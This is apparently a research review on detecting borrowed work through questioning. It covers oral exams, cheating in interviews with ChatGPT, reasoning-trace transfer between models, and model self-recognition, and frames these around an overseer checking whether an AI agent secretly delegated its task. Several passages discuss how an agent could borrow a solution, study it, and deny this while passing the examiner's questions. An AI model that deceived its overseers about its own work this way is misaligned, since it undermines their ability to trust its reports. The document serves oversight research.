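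Graders who have read each other's marks may converge whether or not they are right, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit that they can't rule this out. They also say that showing the grades are correct would take a blind comparison with expert examiners, not just agreement among the models. Their design assumes that students can't improvise consistent answers about decisions in work they didn't do. This is plausible for a student who has barely read the work, but they didn't test it on students known to have submitted work that wasn't their own.

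In their first semester, the examining agent also chose cases predictably, which is a problem for any examination that relies on unpredictable questions. The prompt listed eight business cases and told the agent to pick one at random. It picked the same case in 6 of the first 7 examinations. After the staff removed that case, it picked one other case in 14 of the next 22. A student who heard about this could have prepared for the likely case. In the second semester, ordinary code drew the case, and no case came up in more than 22% of examinations.

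### How often honest students fail

An examiner also needs to know how often people fail when questioned about work they did themselves. Lehtinen and colleagues found that a third of students struggled to explain their own programs. This is the closest figure we have to a false alarm rate for beginners, though only a rough one.

The students were working adults on an open online course in Finland that taught programming in English. After submitting a program, each student answered two or three short written questions about it. The first exercise asked for a function that joins a musical note's name to its pitch, so that "G" and 4 become "G4". Among the students whose programs passed every automatic test, 27 of 72 gave at least one wrong or irrelevant answer. On the second exercise, which involved loops, 20 of 66 did.

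How often students failed depended heavily on the question. Only one student with a working function got the names of its two parameters wrong, but 19 were wrong about where the parameters' values came from when the test page ran. Some failures may have had little to do with understanding. Many students were not native English speakers, and at least one seemed to think that "event listener" and "event handler", which mean the same thing, were different. The questions were also worth few points, and any answer earned them, so some students may not have tried very hard.

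Lehtinen and colleagues didn't rule out copying, so some of the 27 students who failed the questions may have copied their function. Surveys of cheating on written assignments give rates between about 3% and 20%, depending on what counts as cheating. Even if 14 of the 72 students, roughly a fifth, had copied and all 14 had failed, 13 of the 58 honest students (22%) would still have failed. A rule that accused anyone after a single bad answer would therefore be unusable with a class like this one.

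### Direct tests of authorship

The most direct experiment would compare the answers of people known to have bought their work with those of people known to have done it themselves. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest substitute is to compare people's answers about their own work with their answers about someone else's.

In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) questioned 31 researchers about two papers each. Each researcher supplied a paper they had worked on and received an unfamiliar one by email a day before the session. They had 15 minutes per paper to answer eight questions written by a language model. Two were multiple-choice questions about specific facts. The rest asked for the reason behind an unexplained choice, the meaning of a background concept, or a realistic condition under which the method would fail.

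The scores separated the two kinds of paper with an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen own-paper score is higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about 90% of the time. Payan and colleagues didn't set a pass mark, so the AUC doesn't give a single detection rate and false alarm rate. They also warn that an expert who had no part in a paper may answer well, and that a co-author may fail on a part that somebody else did.

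The researchers were roughly like someone who presents another person's work as their own without preparing for questions. They had a day with the unfamiliar paper, but they didn't know exactly what the session was for and had no reason to pretend that the paper was theirs. The result therefore shows that questioning can distinguish authors from people who have had a chance to read the work, but not how well it would work on someone who had spent that day preparing to be questioned. Researchers did not score significantly better on unfamiliar papers from their own field, although with about 16 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate advantage.

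In interviews afterwards, participants said deep questions about minor details gave the best evidence. Questions about a paper's motivation or significance gave less, presumably because anyone who has read the introduction can answer them.

An older method tests only whether people remember their own words. The examiner blanks out words in an essay and asks the supposed author to restore them. *Authorship Verification Using Cloze Test with Large Language Models* (Foltýnek, Kancko and Rychlý, 2025) recounts that in 1982 Barbara Glatt and Edward Haertel blanked every fifth word and found that students who had plagiarised scored lower than those who hadn't. Lionel Standing and Donald Gorassini confirmed this in 1986. In their two experiments, authors restored 84.3% and 84.5% of the words, and non-authors 66.4% and 58.5%. The gap was too small to avoid mistakes about individuals, partly because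 anyone can guess common words such as "of".

Foltýnek and colleagues used a language model to choose better blanks. They looked for common nouns that the model ranked between second and twentieth among its guesses for the gap. Such a word makes sense in the sentence but isn't the obvious choice, so an author has an advantage over a stranger. They tested the method on 23 friends, colleagues and fellow students. Authors restored 84% of the words and non-authors 27%.

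From these averages they calculated how a ten-word test would perform if one document in ten were borrowed. The best rule would be to accuse anyone who restores four words or fewer, which would catch 89.5% of non-authors and falsely accuse about one author in 600. These figures are much better than any for questions about understanding, but they come from a model and have not been observed in a real class. The model treats all authors as equally good at the test and each blank as independent of the others. Foltýnek and colleagues also did not account for how long ago the authors had written their documents, which could greatly affect a test of memory.

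Some examiners try to judge authorship from conversation alone. Church, Drake and Harris (2025), in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education*, built a simulated oral examiner that ends by rating its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the student wrote the essay. Drake answered its questions about an undergraduate essay he had written in 2012, and it gave him 95. The paper reports no test with an impostor, so we can't tell whether someone else who knew the subject well would also have scored 95.

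### Rehearsal

*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) describes oral examinations for physics students who may use AI for their projects. Engelhardt questions each student alone for up to ten minutes. He now plans to strip all comments from the code first, because models annotate their code so thoroughly that a student could pass by reading the comments aloud. He admits that a student who borrowed a program can still paste the stripped code into a model the night before, ask for an explanation and practise answering questions about it.

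His first answer is that the follow-up questions depend on what the student has just said, so nobody can prepare them word for word. He might ask which plots would change if the mass doubled, or which line of the program uses Newton's second law. His second answer is that a student who drills until they can handle such questions has gained the understanding the course was meant to teach. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say much the same about students who rehearse exhaustively for their voice examination, and Sarne and colleagues count preparing with a model's explanation as studying the code.

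For teaching, this seems right. A teacher mainly wants the student to understand the method, and may not mind much whether that came before or after the program. The evidence that questioning forces students to understand is still limited. Engelhardt had held these defences after each assignment for one semester, in courses of three and five students, and planned the first full test of his method for autumn 2026. At Bar-Ilan, students who resat an examination raised their oral score by a median of 11 points. But most had asked to resit because they were unhappy with a low score, and low scores tend to rise on a second attempt even if the student's understanding hasn't changed.

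The same answer fails when it matters who did the work, because even on that answer, someone who borrowed the work and prepared well would pass. If the agent that was told to write the nurses' scheduling program alone took it from a stronger model, then studied it until it could answer any question, the overseer would still be wrong about who wrote the program.

Engelhardt uses the defence to measure students' understanding, not what they can do unaided. To measure unaided ability, he gives weekly coding quizzes in a locked-down browser with no access to AI, because he thinks these are now the only conditions in which anyone can measure it.

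### Live help in interviews

In a remote job interview, a candidate can type each question into a language model and read out the reply, which is the human form of a relay. The best evidence on how often interviewers notice this comes from a small experiment by interviewing.io, a company that sells interview practice. Mroczka describes the experiment in detail in *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?*, and Business Today reported it in February 2024 in *ChatGPT is so good that tech interviewers can't tell*.

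The company told experienced programmers to rely on ChatGPT rather than their own skill during a mock interview. It told the interviewers that the study was about how predictable their decisions were. In 32 usable interviews, no interviewer reported any suspicion of cheating, although a survey afterwards gave them several chances to. Most (72%) were confident in their hiring decision, and one thought the candidate was good enough to work as an interviewer.

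Zero detections out of 32 is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The conditions also favoured the candidates, since the interviews were audio-only and nobody had warned the interviewers. Interviewers who had been warned and could see the candidate's eyes and hands would probably notice more.

The interviewers asked three types of question, which had very different effects:

| Type of question | Interviews | Candidates who passed |
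|---|---|---|
| Taken word for word from a well-known practice site | 11 | 73% |
| Taken from the site and modified | 9 | 67% |
| Written from scratch | 12 | 25% |

The usual pass rate on the platform was 53%. One interviewer said that they normally add a twist or two to a familiar problem to find out whether a candidate has seen it before. This small transfer question would have made little difference here because ChatGPT could solve the modified problems as well. New problems made candidates fail but didn't expose the cheating. When a candidate gave halting answers because they didn't understand what ChatGPT had written, the interviewer attributed this to lack of practice. Models have improved so much since early 2024 that a new problem of this sort would probably no longer stop them.

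Interviewers sometimes catch candidates using AI to cheat. In a survey by The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, 81% of interviewers at large technology companies had suspected a candidate of doing so, and 31% had caught one. The survey had only 63 respondents, some of them at startups. Each interviewer may also have seen many candidates, so these percentages don't measure the share of cheating candidates who get caught.

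*Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) warns against dismissing remote interviews as uninformative, and recommends follow-up questions about the candidate's own decisions. These should help against a candidate who pastes in one polished answer after another, but they help less if the model supplying the answers can follow the whole conversation. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think a fluent student who repeated answers from an earpiece would leave no sign in the transcript or the video, and they know of no complete remedy.

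Church and colleagues therefore recommend supervised rooms with secure computers. The Bar-Ilan students sat in an unattended room, at a workstation that blocked other programs and the web, while two cameras recorded them. The lecturer watched about five minutes of each hour of recording and found no violations. In both cases the room protects against live help, and the questions test understanding.

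### What does not carry over to models

Several things that make oral examinations work on people are missing or different when the examinee is a language model. One is the time it takes to study. A student may need hours to learn to defend a borrowed program, and at some point writing the program becomes easier. Ipeirotis and Rizakos rely on this when they aim to raise the effort of cheating until students can no longer use AI to avoid the work. A model can read a helper's explanation in seconds, however much that helps it. It may also lose what it learnt when the conversation ends, whereas a student who has drilled for an examination takes some of the understanding to the next course. So Engelhardt's reply is weaker for agents, even as an argument about teaching.

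People remember some of their own phrasing and many small decisions, so blanked-out words and questions about minor details separate authors from readers. But an agent with the submission in front of it can restore every blank, whether it wrote the text or received it from a helper. Taking the text away doesn't help if both a solver and a borrower have only what is in the conversation, because both lose it. A solver can also lose its notes and false starts when a task runs longer than the text it can keep in view. It may then know no more than a borrower about how the solution was found, and a question about that history could wrongly flag it for delegating.

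Nerves and language cause some of the false alarms among people. In the NYU survey, 83% of the first group and 63% of the second found the voice examination more stressful than a written one. The system mistook pauses for dropped calls and asked "Are you there?" while students were trying to think. One international student said the hard part was putting thoughts into English under pressure. These problems should matter much less for a model that writes fluent English and can take as long as it needs. But the examiner also loses evidence, because a model that borrowed its solution won't necessarily stumble or fall silent as an unprepared student might. Engelhardt finds that students who only appear to understand tend to paraphrase the syntax of a line where others explain its purpose, but a language model can often explain the purpose of each line straight away, even in a program it has never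 seen before.

Finally, an agent may be able to have an identical copy of itself do the work, which a student can't. Copying could also help the examiner. An overseer who can save the agent's state could put each of a hundred questions to a fresh copy, so that no question gives away what the next one will be about and no answer influences another. This would remove much of the noise in a 16-minute examination with three questions. The overseer could then measure what the agent understands far more exactly, but would still have no record of where the program came from.

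## Experiments on models given another model's reasoning

A model can read a helper's explanation far faster than a student can, but it may not be able to make much use of it. In 2026, three research groups tested something close to this by giving a model part or all of another model's reasoning trace for a problem and checking whether it could then solve the problem.

### Copying an answer or finishing an argument

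In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired each of three small open models (the providers) with each of four weaker ones (the receivers), making twelve pairs. The provider wrote a complete reasoning trace for a problem, and the researchers cut it into ten parts of about equal length. They gave the receiver the same problem with the first part of the trace, then with the first two, and so on up to the whole trace.

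They did this in two modes. In the forced mode, they closed the trace at the cut as though the reasoning were finished, so the receiver had to answer from the partial trace. In the free mode, they left the trace open, so the receiver could continue reasoning before it answered.

The problems came from three benchmarks. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. ZebraLogic has logic puzzles with many clues, and the answer to each puzzle is a whole grid of facts.

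| Benchmark | Providers alone | Receivers alone | Average gap between receiver and provider with the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 70.0–84.4% | 15.6–45.6% | 0.17 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.6–83.2% | 40.7–63.4% | 0.46 points |
| ZebraLogic | 79.6–96.0% | 8.1–61.9% | 3.63 points |

The gaps are averages over all twelve pairs and both modes, so they may hide some variation. Part of the ZebraLogic gap seems to come from answers in the wrong format. Even so, receivers that solved fewer than half of the AIME problems alone ended up, on average, almost exactly as accurate as their providers. An overseer who saw only the final answers could not distinguish the receivers from the providers.

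A full trace usually states the answer somewhere, so the receivers could copy it, and in the forced mode on AIME they mostly did. Among problems that the provider solved and the receiver eventually got right, 94.5% of the receivers' first correct answers came only once the correct number was already in the text. With one provider whose results the paper plots, the receivers' own ability hardly mattered, because they only had to find a number. The accuracy of all four receivers rose almost in step as the trace got longer, although the best of them could solve about three times as many AIME problems alone as the worst.

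In the free mode, 88.1% of first correct answers came before the answer had appeared in the provider's trace. On one problem, the provider first stated the answer 70% of the way through its trace. Receivers in the forced mode were right only from that point on, while several in the free mode finished the argument themselves and were right earlier.

The 88.1% may exaggerate how much the traces helped, since it appears to include problems that a receiver could have solved without one. Cheng and colleagues also looked at 494 cases in which the receiver failed without a trace but succeeded with a partial trace that did not yet contain the answer. They used a language model to label what each partial trace contributed. In 235 cases it was a general approach, such as an equation to set up or a way to split the problem into cases. In 234 it was concrete progress, such as an intermediate result,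 and the other 25 were mixed or unclear. The labels are rough (the researchers checked 50 by hand and agreed with 42), but they suggest that a helper can usefully supply either a plan or some of the working.

The other benchmarks fall in between. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers in the forced mode came before the trace had given the answer, probably because the receivers already knew some of the subject matter. On ZebraLogic, receivers in the forced mode first got the whole grid right when the trace had filled in an average of 82.8% of it. In the free mode, they needed only 37.7% and worked out the rest.

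The difference between the two modes matters more to an examiner than the small gaps in the table. A model in the forced mode is much like an unprepared borrower, who has the helper's text and can find things in it. A model in the free mode can use the same text as a starting point for its own reasoning. Becoming a studied borrower therefore depends less on the material an agent receives than on the chance to reason about it. An agent that handed in a program unread may still get that chance during the examination if the examiner lets it think for as long as it likes before answering.

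### How much a helper has to supply

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of a reasoning trace contributes to reaching the correct answer. They define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that a model continuing from it answers correctly. They estimated this by having the model continue from the same point 128 times and counting the correct answers.

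The potential often jumps at one step. For example, a problem from the 1989 AIME asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. For any n, n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 is the square of n² + 3n + 1, so with n = 28 the answer is 784 + 84 + 1, or 869. Someone who is told the identity can finish in a few seconds, without multiplying the four numbers.

Bachmann and colleagues then gave weak models parts of traces from strong ones. The weakest receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, got traces from a much larger model in the same family and from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different company. Two older models got parts of a tidied-up solution instead. As little as the first 20% of a trace let the weaker models solve problems they had failed before. Traces from a different family also helped, but less than traces from the same family.

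This makes partial delegation hard to detect by questioning. An agent that borrows the first fifth of an argument and works out the rest could answer most questions about its solution as a solver would, because it did solve most of it. To catch the delegation, an examiner would have to ask a question about the borrowed part that the helper's text doesn't already answer.

Reasoning models also differ in how much their traces help other models, and the best problem-solvers don't always produce the most helpful traces. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from twelve open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic problems. They showed progressively longer parts of each trace to two weak models, which could write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering. A reasoning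 model's transfer utility is the weak models' average accuracy across all these lengths. A second measure captures how evenly the help is spread along the trace. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all twelve reasoning models had solved.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first for transfer utility, with an accuracy of 70%. Across all the models, higher accuracy went with slightly lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39). The ranking stayed much the same when Roytburg and colleagues left out every partial trace that already contained the answer, so leaked answers don't explain it. A more likely reason is that some strong models skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Kimi's traces were long and repetitive, which is useful to a weaker model.

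The strongest available helper isn't necessarily the most dangerous one, because a terse trace can leave an agent with a correct solution but large gaps in its understanding, which an overseer's questions might expose. The overseer loses this advantage if the agent can ask the helper to fill in the missing steps. Roytburg and colleagues left out commercial models such as GPT-5 because their makers provide only summaries of the reasoning. An agent that borrows from one of those models will usually get the solution and a summary, unless it asks for more.

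### Explaining a concept and using it

All three experiments gave the receiver the original problem again and graded its final answer. Nobody asked the receivers why the provider had chosen one route over another, or changed the problem to see whether they could still solve it. Most of the receivers were also small models. The results show that a receiver can finish the provider's reasoning, but defending that reasoning is a different ability, and language models are often good at one and poor at the other.

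*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts by explaining why examinations work on people. A short examination can't cover everything a student might get wrong, but it works because people misunderstand things in only a few, fairly predictable ways. Somebody who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get nearly every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

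Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant text as valid or invalid, and f* as the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of all interpretations that people actually have. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that any f in F that agrees with f* on those questions is f*. A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. But this guarantee covers only interpretations in F, so a language model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person would can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

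The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and used the definition of each concept as its keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model got a definition right, the researchers asked it to classify examples of the concept, generate an example under some constraint, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The share of failures, which they call the potemkin rate, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

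The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The reported rate is 0.55 because a model that guesses would get about half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would correspond to guessing. The other two rates didn't need this adjustment, so the models failed those tasks about 40% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

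*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human baseline. Students memorise definitions too, and many people who can define a haiku would struggle to write one. The criticism is fair, because Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but didn't give people the same tasks. However, the post is wrong to halve all three rates, since only the first had been doubled.

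An examiner of AI agents needs to know whether a good explanation predicts good use, so the comparison with people matters less. In these models, good explanations predicted good use rather poorly. Asking a few more questions didn't help much. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter keystone that required some correct classifications as well as the definition, and models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further classification questions.

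In another early study, *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had five models from 2024 explain a topic, write questions based on the explanation, and then answer those questions without seeing the explanation. The models did worse on their own questions than on MMLU-Pro. Bad questions may explain some of the difference, because the models also wrote the answer key.

### Newer models

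Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024, and models have improved greatly since. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tried the same idea with three newer commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open ones (MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5). They used 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

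Beger and colleagues gave the models five other tasks on each rule. The models had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs follow it, make a new pair, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first grid. The three commercial models solved 84% to 89% of the original puzzles, and the two open ones solved 63% and 73%. But the models passed all five other tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their original scores. No model passed all five on more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand.

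Some of the drop is expected, since a model has more chances to fail on five tasks than on one. But the models also contradicted themselves. Beger and colleagues looked at cases where a model had written a correct program for the rule but got another task wrong. On the ARC puzzles, the wrong answer matched the model's own program only 21.1% of the time, so in most of these cases the model had failed to follow a rule it wrote correctly elsewhere, rather than consistently misunderstanding it.

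Writing the program was among the hardest of the five tasks, whereas definitions were easy for the older models. This is probably because a model has read many definitions of a haiku but has to work out the rule of a new puzzle itself. Stating the rule is easy for a borrower, because its helper has already written the explanation.

Other papers find the same gap between stating a rule and applying it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes a poker-playing agent that put its chance of winning at 0.42 and correctly restated a rule to raise if that chance was above about 0.22, but didn't raise because it considered the hand to be of "marginal strength". Such misapplied rules were one of three comparable sources of error. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models can usually tell when a term is used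 in the wrong context, but are unreliable at judging whether a definition is complete and sometimes reject correct ones.

In people, the abilities to carry out a task, explain it, predict its results, find errors in it and say what would happen if something changed tend to occur together, though not perfectly. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that these abilities are less closely tied in language models, and that "polyphonic" understanding may be a better name for this than an illusion of understanding. Under either name, a good answer to one kind of question gives an examiner weak evidence of how well the model would answer the others.

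### Solvers fail these questions too

Beger and colleagues tested models that had not borrowed their solutions. In their main example, GPT-5.4 solved the original puzzle but failed all five of the other tasks. An examiner who asked the agent to use its solution, and treated failure as a sign of borrowing, would have raised a false alarm.

GPT-5.4 was also retested on 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five tasks, with ten fresh sets of examples for each puzzle. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20. An examiner who asks enough questions and accuses the agent after any mistake will therefore eventually accuse most solvers, including ones that answered everything correctly the first time.

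Real solvers might do better. Each of these tasks started in a fresh context, so GPT-5.4 had no record of having solved the puzzle, and a solver that could see its notes might make fewer mistakes. Most of the models also ran on low reasoning settings. The rates are best taken as a warning that false alarms could be common.

Questions about programs carry the same risk. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) tested models on what code would do when run, then changed the inputs and tested them again. GPT-5.4 answered all 58 of the original questions correctly but only 43.1% of the changed ones. If one wrong answer to a changed question were enough to accuse an agent, GPT-5.4 would have been accused 57% of the time. The comparison is harsh on GPT-5.4 because the changes came from a search for ones it would get wrong. However, two models not used in the search also lost about half their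 accuracy, falling from 48.3% to 24.1% and from 46.6% to 24.1%.

One way to change a problem is to make it unsolvable by removing something it needs. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of models that solved a competition problem every time but were right only 10% of the time after an expert made it unsolvable. The organisers picked these examples to illustrate large drops, so the examples don't show how common the failure is. For the nurses' schedule, the examiner might leave too few nurses for the night shifts, without saying so, and see whether the agent notices.

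Some solvers may even have no explanation to give. Bachmann and colleagues found correct traces in which the potential stayed near zero until the very end, and they attributed nearly all of them to guessing. In one, a small model reasoned at length without progress, then gave the right answer while stating that its reasoning didn't support it. On AIME, these late jumps occurred in 20% of correct traces from the smallest model they tested without reasoning training, and in none from their larger reasoning model. A model that guesses correctly has produced its own answer but would fail almost any question about how it got there.

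### Why transfer questions still tell more

Even with these false alarms, an agent's answer to a transfer question is usually better evidence than its explanation of the solution. A helper's text already explains the solution, so the agent can find the answer there and repeat it, as the receivers did in the forced mode on AIME. The text won't include the answer to a transfer question unless the helper foresaw the question, so the agent has to reason further from what it has, which a weak agent may not be able to do.

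A question can be useful even if solvers often fail it, as long as borrowers fail it more often. Suppose solvers answer a transfer question well 70% of the time and studied borrowers 40% of the time (these numbers are also invented), and the overseer initially puts the chance of borrowing at 10%. Three good answers lower that chance to 2%, and three bad answers raise it to 47%. With the easier questions in the earlier example, three good answers lowered it only to 9.4%.

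The true percentages are unknown and will differ between models. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer of the original ARC puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 (63.4% against 72.9%), but passed all five of the other tasks almost twice as often (38.6% against 20.6%). If an agent can solve the task alone, an overseer can at least measure how often it fails questions about its own solutions. The overseer can run it many times without access to a helper and ask it the same questions after each successful run.

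This would also correct for people being bad at guessing what a model will find difficult. On an AIME problem about a woman's walk to a coffee shop, Bachmann and colleagues found that a small model's potential rose only slightly when it set up two equations and solved for the first unknown. Its potential rose much more when it put that value back into an equation to get the second unknown, which most people would consider the easy part. An examiner who chose questions by intuition might well have asked about the wrong step.

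Asking varied questions reveals more failures than repeating the same one. Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the 20 puzzles it had passed. At least one failure occurred in 25.5% of trials when they gave it each of the five tasks once, compared with 20.2% when they gave it one task five times. A varied interview is therefore a better test of understanding, but not necessarily a better test for borrowing, because GPT-5.4 had worked out the rule itself in every case where it failed.

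When the models judged whether a pair of grids followed the rule, they missed mistakes made by people much more often than most mistakes made by a program. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the human mistakes and at most about 3% of any other kind. So an examiner might show the agent a version of the schedule program containing a mistake that a human programmer has made, and ask whether it works. Someone who has tried to solve the problem is more likely to have met that mistake before, although nobody has tested whether this is true of models.

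A strong studied borrower may still pass all of these questions, just as a well-rehearsed student may pass an oral examination.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have asked the same questions of models known to have solved a problem and models known to have borrowed the solution. The closest is probably *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), from the University of Illinois, which tested an AI examiner on simulated students. Some tried to get the answers out of the examiner, and others confidently made things up. But they were language models playing a role, and the test didn't compare students who had done a piece of work with ones who had borrowed it.

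A direct experiment looks feasible. It could use programming tasks that the agent solves alone in about half of its attempts, so that solving and borrowing are both realistic. Each successful attempt produces a program and a full record of the work. The examiner questions that solver, then gives the same program to fresh copies of the agent as borrowed work, and asks them the same questions. Since everyone is defending the same program, the groups differ only in what else they have:

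- Solvers have the full record of their own work.
- Unprepared borrowers have only the program.
- Some studied borrowers have the program and a short explanation.
- Other studied borrowers have the program and the reasoning trace behind it.
- A control group of borrowers has the complete record, with nothing in it to show that it came from another copy.

The control group and the solvers are the same model with the same text, so their answers have the same distribution and no questions should separate them. If the test seemed to catch the control group, the experiment would be flawed. When the helper and the agent are the same model, questions can therefore detect at most whether the agent has the record of the work.

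A second version would take the borrowed programs from a stronger model, since that is where an agent is more likely to get help in practice. Solvers and borrowers would then be answering questions about different programs, and graders might recognise the stronger model's style, so graders should see only the answers where possible. Transfer questions help here because a computer can grade the adapted program by running it on hidden tests.

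Both versions should vary how long the agent may reason before it answers, since that made a large difference on AIME. The examiner also has to avoid giving away the answers. In the Illinois system, the part that talks to the student receives only instructions on what to ask next, and a hidden evaluator has the marking scheme. The team still had to make sure the grading credited only the student's ideas and not the interviewer's.

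The main result would be the share of each group of borrowers that the test catches at a fixed false alarm rate, reported separately for each kind of question. Measuring a low false alarm rate requires many solvers. If the test flagged none of 300 solvers, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%.

This design doesn't work for tasks that the agent can never solve alone, because there would be no agents that solved the task themselves to compare with those given another model's reasoning. The overseer then mainly needs to know whether the agent could have done the work. A new task of the same difficulty, with no helper available, would test that more directly than any question about the old one.

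## Experiments on whether models can say what they produced and how

An examiner can also ask the agent whether it wrote the solution and how it found it. An agent that borrowed its solution may lie in response. An honest agent that solved the problem itself may be unable to answer accurately, in which case the questions cause false alarms.

A solver that still has the full record of its work can look up the answers. Without the record, it has only the text itself. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of what models know about themselves, treats recognising one's own writing as a judgement made without memory. The model can't remember writing a text, so it can only notice that the text resembles what it usually writes.

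### Recognising one's own text

In 2025, most models were bad at recognizing their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then asked every model whether it had written each text. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% a model would score by always saying no, since nine texts in ten came from other models.

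GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never said they had written a text, even when they had, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all the texts. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as chance. At least 94% of their picks were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the grounds that it was unwise to claim authorship without being certain. In another, it ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the mistaken assumption that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

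An examiner who took "I didn't write that" as an admission that the text came from elsewhere would have falsely accused GPT-5 over nearly every text it wrote.

Some models are better at recognizing their own writing. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on one-sentence summaries of news articles, with about 30 summaries of each kind. The model claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and almost never claimed ones written by people. But it was about as likely to claim summaries from a base model, which lacks the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its answers also depended on the persona it had been told to adopt when writing. It claimed summaries it had written as a librarian with a probability of 0.89, but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate.

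So Llama seems to recognise the usual style of an assistant rather than text it wrote itself. A solver that had to write in an unusual style might therefore fail to recognise its own work.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models show a kind of recognition of their own writing that they don't put into words. Five models from different companies each read all five models' answers to the same 20 questions. Every model was most certain about the next word when reading its own answer. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models tested and strongest in the largest, and the base version of Llama did not show it at all.

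These results don't contradict those of Bai and colleagues, who tested other models on other kinds of text. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) calls the question contested and notes that a separate classifier can tell with high accuracy which model wrote a text. An overseer who suspects a particular helper would probably learn more by comparing the solution with samples of that helper's work than by asking the agent, unless the agent had rewritten what it received.

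Whether a model says it wrote a text can also depend on how the text is labelled in the conversation. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, the system that sets the rules, or the model itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put identical text under each of the three labels and asked 25 open models who had written it. Thirteen of the models represented the text differently internally when it had their own label, and seven of those could also say that it was theirs. For example, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B said it had written the text was 0.77 under its own label and at most 0.07 under the others.

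Li and colleagues then edited this internal difference in six of the seven models. When they removed it, the models stopped claiming their own messages. When they added it to a user's message, the models became more likely to claim that message, though the size of this effect varied widely.

The text under a model's label did not have to come from that model, so these models were going by the label. If an agent that goes by the label copies a helper's program into its own message, and the helper's reply later drops out of the conversation, the agent could claim in good faith that it wrote the program. The other 18 models' answers would be poor evidence because those models couldn't reliably pick out even the messages with their own label.

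### Noticing inserted text

Another way to test recognition is to force a model to say something and then ask whether it meant to. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then replaced the reply with a random word such as "bread". When asked whether the word was intentional, the models typically said it was an accident.

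Lindsey then repeated the test, but while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced reply, he injected the pattern of internal activity that goes with the word "bread". Claude Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often, and in some cases made up a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the pattern for an unrelated word had a smaller effect, and injecting the right pattern after the forced reply did not produce the effect. The model therefore seems to have checked the word against what it had been about to say.

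G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the model largely settles on a food before it writes its first word. They sometimes started the answer for it with "Haggis is" and told it to report afterwards whether someone had inserted those words.

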